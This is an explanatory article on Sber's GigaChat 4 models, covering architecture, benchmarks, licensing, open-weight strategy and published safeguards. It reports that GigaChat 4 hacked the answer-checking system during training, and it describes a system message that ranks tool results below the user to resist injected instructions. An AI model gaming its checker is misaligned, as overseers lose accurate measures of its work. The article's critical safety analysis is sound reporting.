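Sber presented GigaChat 4 and GigaChat 4 37B at AI Journey on 26 November 2026, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). Sber published the weights of both, but on different terms. It also released the base version and checkpoints of the larger model, according to Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026).

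GigaChat 4 continues the hybrid design. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 48 linear-attention layers and 16 layers of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which picks out the most relevant earlier text. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts, and one shared expert always runs. The model can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, four times as many as GigaChat 3.5. The developers also raised planned pre-training from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion.

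Sber designed GigaChat 4 to work as an agent that plans a task, uses tools such as code and search, and checks its own results. It can work for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. In one demonstration, it turned the data from a *Mario* game cartridge into a Mac application without the original source code. Users can switch between instant answers and longer reasoning in the same model, whereas GigaChat 3.5 needed a separate model for each.

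*Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), a Pskov Information Agency report based on Sber's press material, includes among GigaChat 4's accomplishments that it was the first Sber model to hack the system that checked its answers during training. The system stopped checking answers and began solving the mathematics problems for the model. Researchers call this reward hacking and usually treat it as a fault in training, since the model earns its score without doing the task.

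Sber compared GigaChat 4 with five open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai. GigaChat 4 came first in Russian dialogue with 86 points, ahead of Qwen 3.5 with 82, and tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks at 87. The comparison omitted Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which Faisal ranks at the top among open models.

The individual test results in Sber's technical report are more mixed. GigaChat 4 is competitive on common programming tests but some way behind the best open models on hard knowledge and long engineering work. It scored 80.89% on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 71.26%, well above DeepSeek 4.1's 61.80% but below Mistral Large 4's 77.78%. It did much worse than DeepSeek on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (23.91% against 43.42%), and on the long software tasks of DeepSWE (35.40% against 74.34%).

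Outside tests cover earlier versions. *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science*, from the Moscow technical university Skoltech, describes an examination in March 2026. GigaChat answered 76.9% of 500 new multiple-choice questions correctly, and a panel of eight scientists then graded it 4, or "good", on the Russian five-point scale. That month, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.712 on the MERA benchmark and ranked 22nd, four months after the 3 Ultra Preview had ranked first. MERA is only partly an outside test, because Fenogenova and Markov helped create it.

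The GigaChat team ran its March submission to MERA on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States bars companies from selling to Russia. How the team got access to them is unknown. Sber's published instructions for GigaChat 4 are also written for H100s, in two servers with eight each. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 708 gigabytes, too much for one server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, which has 640. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs four such servers. Most companies would have to rent this equipment. American users must also consider the US sanctions on Sberbank, regardless of what the MIT licence permits.

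GigaChat 4 37B is much easier to run. Its weights fit on a single H100, and simple experiments can run on an ordinary laptop, according to *Сбер выпустил самую быструю и эффективную модель линейки GigaChat* (2026), a Sberbank advertisement in В городе N. Sber trained it from scratch rather than shrinking the larger model. By Sber's figures, it averaged 81.1 on 14 tests, against 77.2 for GigaChat 3.5, which is more than eleven times its size, and beat Qwen 3.6 35B by 62.8 to 59.1 over 31 tests. Most of its advantage over Qwen came from a large lead in general skills, and the two were about level in programming, science and agent tasks.

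The advertisement recommends the 37B model for companies' own servers, but the licence on the published weights covers only non-commercial use by individuals. A business can use the model through Sber's cloud platform, and would presumably need a separate agreement to run it in-house. A business can run the far larger GigaChat 4 without Sber's permission, but it needs sixteen H100 GPUs to do so.

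## What has Sber said about open release and safety?

Sber's executives have explained several times why the company publishes model weights. Its technical documents contain much less about safety, and the fullest discussion is a short ethical statement in the 2025 paper on GigaChat-A3B.

### Why Sber publishes weights

When Sberbank released ruGPT-3 in 2020, it wrote that only English speakers had been able to appreciate GPT-3 and that it had decided to correct this. It hoped the published models would help Russian researchers and developers, few of whom could have trained such powerful models themselves, to build their own products and solve scientific and business problems.

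By November 2025, when Sber published its first GigaChat 3 models, it was presenting open release as a benefit to the whole country. Andrey Belevtsev made this argument in Business Report's *Europe's largest open-source AI release* (2025). The site labels the article "partnered content", so it is better evidence of the message Sber wanted to send than of its motives. Belevtsev said Sber wanted to become "an open foundation for innovation nationwide". He said any Russian company, from a bank to a startup, could install the models on its own closed systems and train them further on internal documents without sending confidential data outside. He called this technological sovereignty.

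Three weeks earlier, the bank had told Interfax that its AI platform ran on Russian infrastructure and reflected national priorities on security and openness. Its reasons unsurprisingly match state policy, since Russia's National Wealth Fund holds 50% plus one voting share of Sber, according to Faisal.

Anton Frolov, who heads the generative AI division, gave a more international reason in an interview with TNGlobal. He wants Russian AI to become "part of the global technology stack", the shared tools that developers everywhere build on. He thinks each team that builds on a company's models enlarges that company's ecosystem, and that the success of Chinese developers shows that openness increases influence without destroying competitive advantage. He also proposed joint research programmes and co-authored papers with China.

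The download counts show little sign of that influence. Hugging Face showed 1,308 downloads in a month for the main version of *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* and 195 for its predecessor. These counts leave out other formats and copies hosted elsewhere, and one download can serve a whole company, but they are still small for models meant to become part of a global standard.

### The case for training from scratch

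Sber could have published Russian adaptations of Chinese or American models, which would have been much cheaper. Frolov's main objection is that whoever controls pre-training controls the final product. He compares adapting someone else's model to modifying a program without its source code, which is possible but difficult and risky. He argues that further training damages the model's basic knowledge. He warns that access to open models could end at any moment, or that their developers might not release the next version.

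The test results in *GigaChat Family* don't support the claim about damaged knowledge. Two adapted models, T-lite and RuadaptQwen (a Russian version of Alibaba's Qwen), scored 0.552 and 0.536 overall on MERA, against 0.512 for the first open GigaChat-A3B chat model. Both also scored higher on MaMuRAMu, the benchmark's broad knowledge test. A3B scored about twice as high on questions from the Russian school-leaving examination, with 0.325 against 0.147 for T-lite and 0.162 for RuadaptQwen. The adapted models use at least twice as many parameters for each token, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it does show that adaptation was a workable alternative at this size.

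A clearer benefit of controlling pre-training is being able to choose the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The best of the GigaChat team's candidates fitted an average of 4.18 characters of Russian into a token, compared with 3.40 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 2.70 for Qwen 2's. At those rates, a Russian document takes about 35% fewer tokens than with Qwen 2, so it needs less computation to process. A team that adapts a foreign model usually inherits its tokenizer, and replacing it means retraining part of the model.

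Frolov's warning about losing access is only half right, because a developer can close an online service or remove a download page but can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. The risk is that future versions may not be available on the same terms. Sber released GigaChat 3 Lightning under the MIT licence, but not GigaChat 4 37B. A business that took Belevtsev's advice and built on Lightning can keep using it, but it can't run the newer model on its own servers under the same terms.

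Even when Sber trains models from scratch, it still relies on other companies' openness. Its recent models use designs that DeepSeek published, and if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their research, Sber would have to do more of that work itself.

### What the MIT licence permits

Antipov explains that the MIT licence allows anyone to use GigaChat 4 commercially, modify it and redistribute it. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence also disclaims any warranty and protects the publisher from liability.

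The licence sets no safety conditions. It has no list of forbidden uses, and it doesn't require anyone to keep the original safeguards, test a modified version or report an accident. Ordinary law still applies to how people use the model. Sber released the Kandinsky 5.0 image and video generators, which can produce clips of up to ten seconds, alongside GigaChat 3 under the same terms.

The ethical statement in *GigaChat Family* is stricter than the licence. The team writes that its research should not contribute to censorship, disinformation, the dehumanising of people or their beliefs, or harmful and discriminatory content. It also names "legislative applications" as a use to avoid. These wishes are not terms of use, and the team notes elsewhere in the paper that the licence permits commercial use, re-hosting and fine-tuning "without restrictions".

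To address misuse, the team points to a "censorship filter" that is meant to reduce inappropriate content. The filter is part of the API, the paid connection through which other programs use Sber's models. The name is odd in a statement that opposes censorship, and may be a clumsy translation of "content filter". The larger problem is that people who download the weights can run the model without the filter, and can also fine-tune it in ways that weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

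### The safeguards Sber has described

In the 2020 post that announced ruGPT-3, Sber's developers said that a "chatter" like their small-talk assistant Joy could not be used without some safeguards. They wrote rules, which they called microintents, that gave controlled answers to some of the most sensitive questions, and they added a separate model to dodge provocative ones. Both safeguards were part of the assistant, and the post does not offer an equivalent to people who downloaded ruGPT-3.

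With GigaChat, Sber moved some of its safety work into training. Professional annotators, called AI trainers in the paper, compared answers from different versions of the model and selected the best. Their criteria included safety, factual accuracy, attention to context and whether the answer followed the instructions. The paper doesn't define a safe answer or explain what annotators did when the safest answer was also the least helpful. It divides the roughly 250,000 fine-tuning examples into nine subject areas, including science, text editing and business. Safety isn't one of them, though examples of refusals may be included under general chats.

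A later safeguard is a written message that the software places before every conversation. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), the benchmark's record for that model, reproduces it in full. Sber gives its own message the highest priority, for matters such as safety policy that nobody else in the conversation may override. Instructions from outside developers come next, followed by the user's and then results from tools. So if a web page the model reads contains hidden instructions, the model is supposed to follow the user instead.

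In the same message, Sber tells GigaChat to answer safely and in accordance with current Russian law. These are different requirements. Since March 2022, it has been a crime in Russia to spread what the authorities regard as false information about the armed forces, so a lawful answer about the war in Ukraine may leave out accurate information. Sber doesn't explain there how the model should handle such questions. Avoiding them would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 ethical statement, which also opposes infringing people's right to information.

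Anyone who runs the weights can edit or delete this message. The model may keep some of the behaviour from its training, but the order of priority no longer protects Sber's rules once someone else writes the top message.

Sber has also described a privacy measure in which GigaChat's long-term memory automatically deletes outdated or sensitive data, according to Business Report. But the message for GigaChat 3.1 says that when a fact about the user changes or is deleted, the records of earlier facts stay in the list that the model receives. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though another part of the service may remove sensitive entries before they reach the list.

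### How GigaChat scores on "harmlessness"

The main published measure of GigaChat's safety is ruHHH, a part of MERA that covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each question presents a request and two replies, and the model has to choose the reply that better meets the criterion in the instructions. Its score is the share of correct choices. MERA's task description, *ruHHH*, acknowledges that the three categories are subjective and can contradict each other.

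The test has 178 questions. The published scores are consistent with a split of 61 on honesty, 59 on helpfulness and 58 on harmlessness, so the harmlessness scores can be converted into numbers of correct answers. Most of the figures below come from *GigaChat Family*. Those for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, ruGPT-3.5 and random guessing come from MERA's records, including *ruGPT-3.5 13B* (2024).

| | Honest | Helpful | Harmless | Correct out of 58 on harmlessness |
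|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.705 | 0.797 | 0.948 | 55 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX (service only) | 0.803 | 0.831 | 0.948 | 55 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra (open) | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.931 | 54 |
| GigaChat-A3B 1.5 (open) | 0.689 | 0.831 | 0.793 | 46 |
| GigaChat-A3B, first chat version (open) | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.759 | 44 |
| GigaChat-A3B, base model (open) | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 32 |
| ruGPT-3.5 (open) | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 27 |
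| Random guessing | 0.492 | 0.525 | 0.552 | 32 |

In early 2025 the model Sber kept on its own servers matched humans on harmlessness, while the first open A3B chat model got 11 more questions wrong. That gap is probably too large to be chance. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because with only 58 questions a score near 0.76 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A3B 1.5's two extra correct answers therefore don't show that it was safer than the first version. By March 2026 the open GigaChat 3.1 Ultra was only one correct answer behind the closed GigaChat 2 MAX.

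The A3B base model did no better than MERA's random guesses at recognising the harmless reply, so the chat model's ability to do this came almost entirely from later training. Sber publishes base models as well as chat models, so a person who wants a GigaChat without that training can download a base model instead of having to remove the training from a chat model.

High scores on ruHHH are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. The model only chooses between replies written by others, and a model that recognises the better reply may still write a dangerous one when a user asks for it. The test doesn't measure how a model responds to persistent attempts to talk it out of a refusal, whether it has knowledge that would help someone carry out an attack, or how it behaves as an agent working for hours with access to code and files. Testing agent behaviour has become more important with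 GigaChat 4, which tampered with the system that checked its answers during training.

Results for other companies' models suggest that the test is fairly easy. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.966 on harmlessness, above the human result, although its overall MERA score was only 0.486. GPT-4o scored 0.862 on harmlessness and 0.642 overall.

Some of the people who made the test also worked on GigaChat. Fenogenova, who helped evaluate the model, is the first-named author of *MERA* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. Nikita Savushkin, another of its authors, helped prepare GigaChat's fine-tuning data. This is not evidence that anyone trained the model on the answers. But the benchmark's datasets are public, so any developer's training text could include the questions by accident. A private test by an organisation with no stake in GigaChat would be more convincing.

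### Risk thresholds and dangerous capabilities

Some AI developers publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. They commit to adding safeguards or delaying a release if a model reaches a threshold. These policies matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw them after discovering a problem.

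*GigaChat Family* contains no such threshold, no test for dangerous abilities and no conditions under which Sber would withhold a model. The team acknowledges that its training text may have introduced stereotypes and biases, and it calls for thorough evaluation before people use the models in unfamiliar areas. The model cards for GigaChat 3.5 and its predecessor, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, have no safety section. The 3.1 card describes stricter quality checks on the training data, but the checks it lists cover formatting and answer structure. Developers often leave internal tests out of a model card, so these omissions are weak evidence about what Sber checks before a release.

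In the 2025 paper, the closest thing to a test of dangerous knowledge is CyberMetric, a set of cybersecurity questions. The first A3B chat model scored 0.798 and GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.832, both below T-lite's 0.883. The team presents a higher score as better performance. The same knowledge can also help attackers, but the paper doesn't discuss whether the scores should affect the decision to publish the weights.
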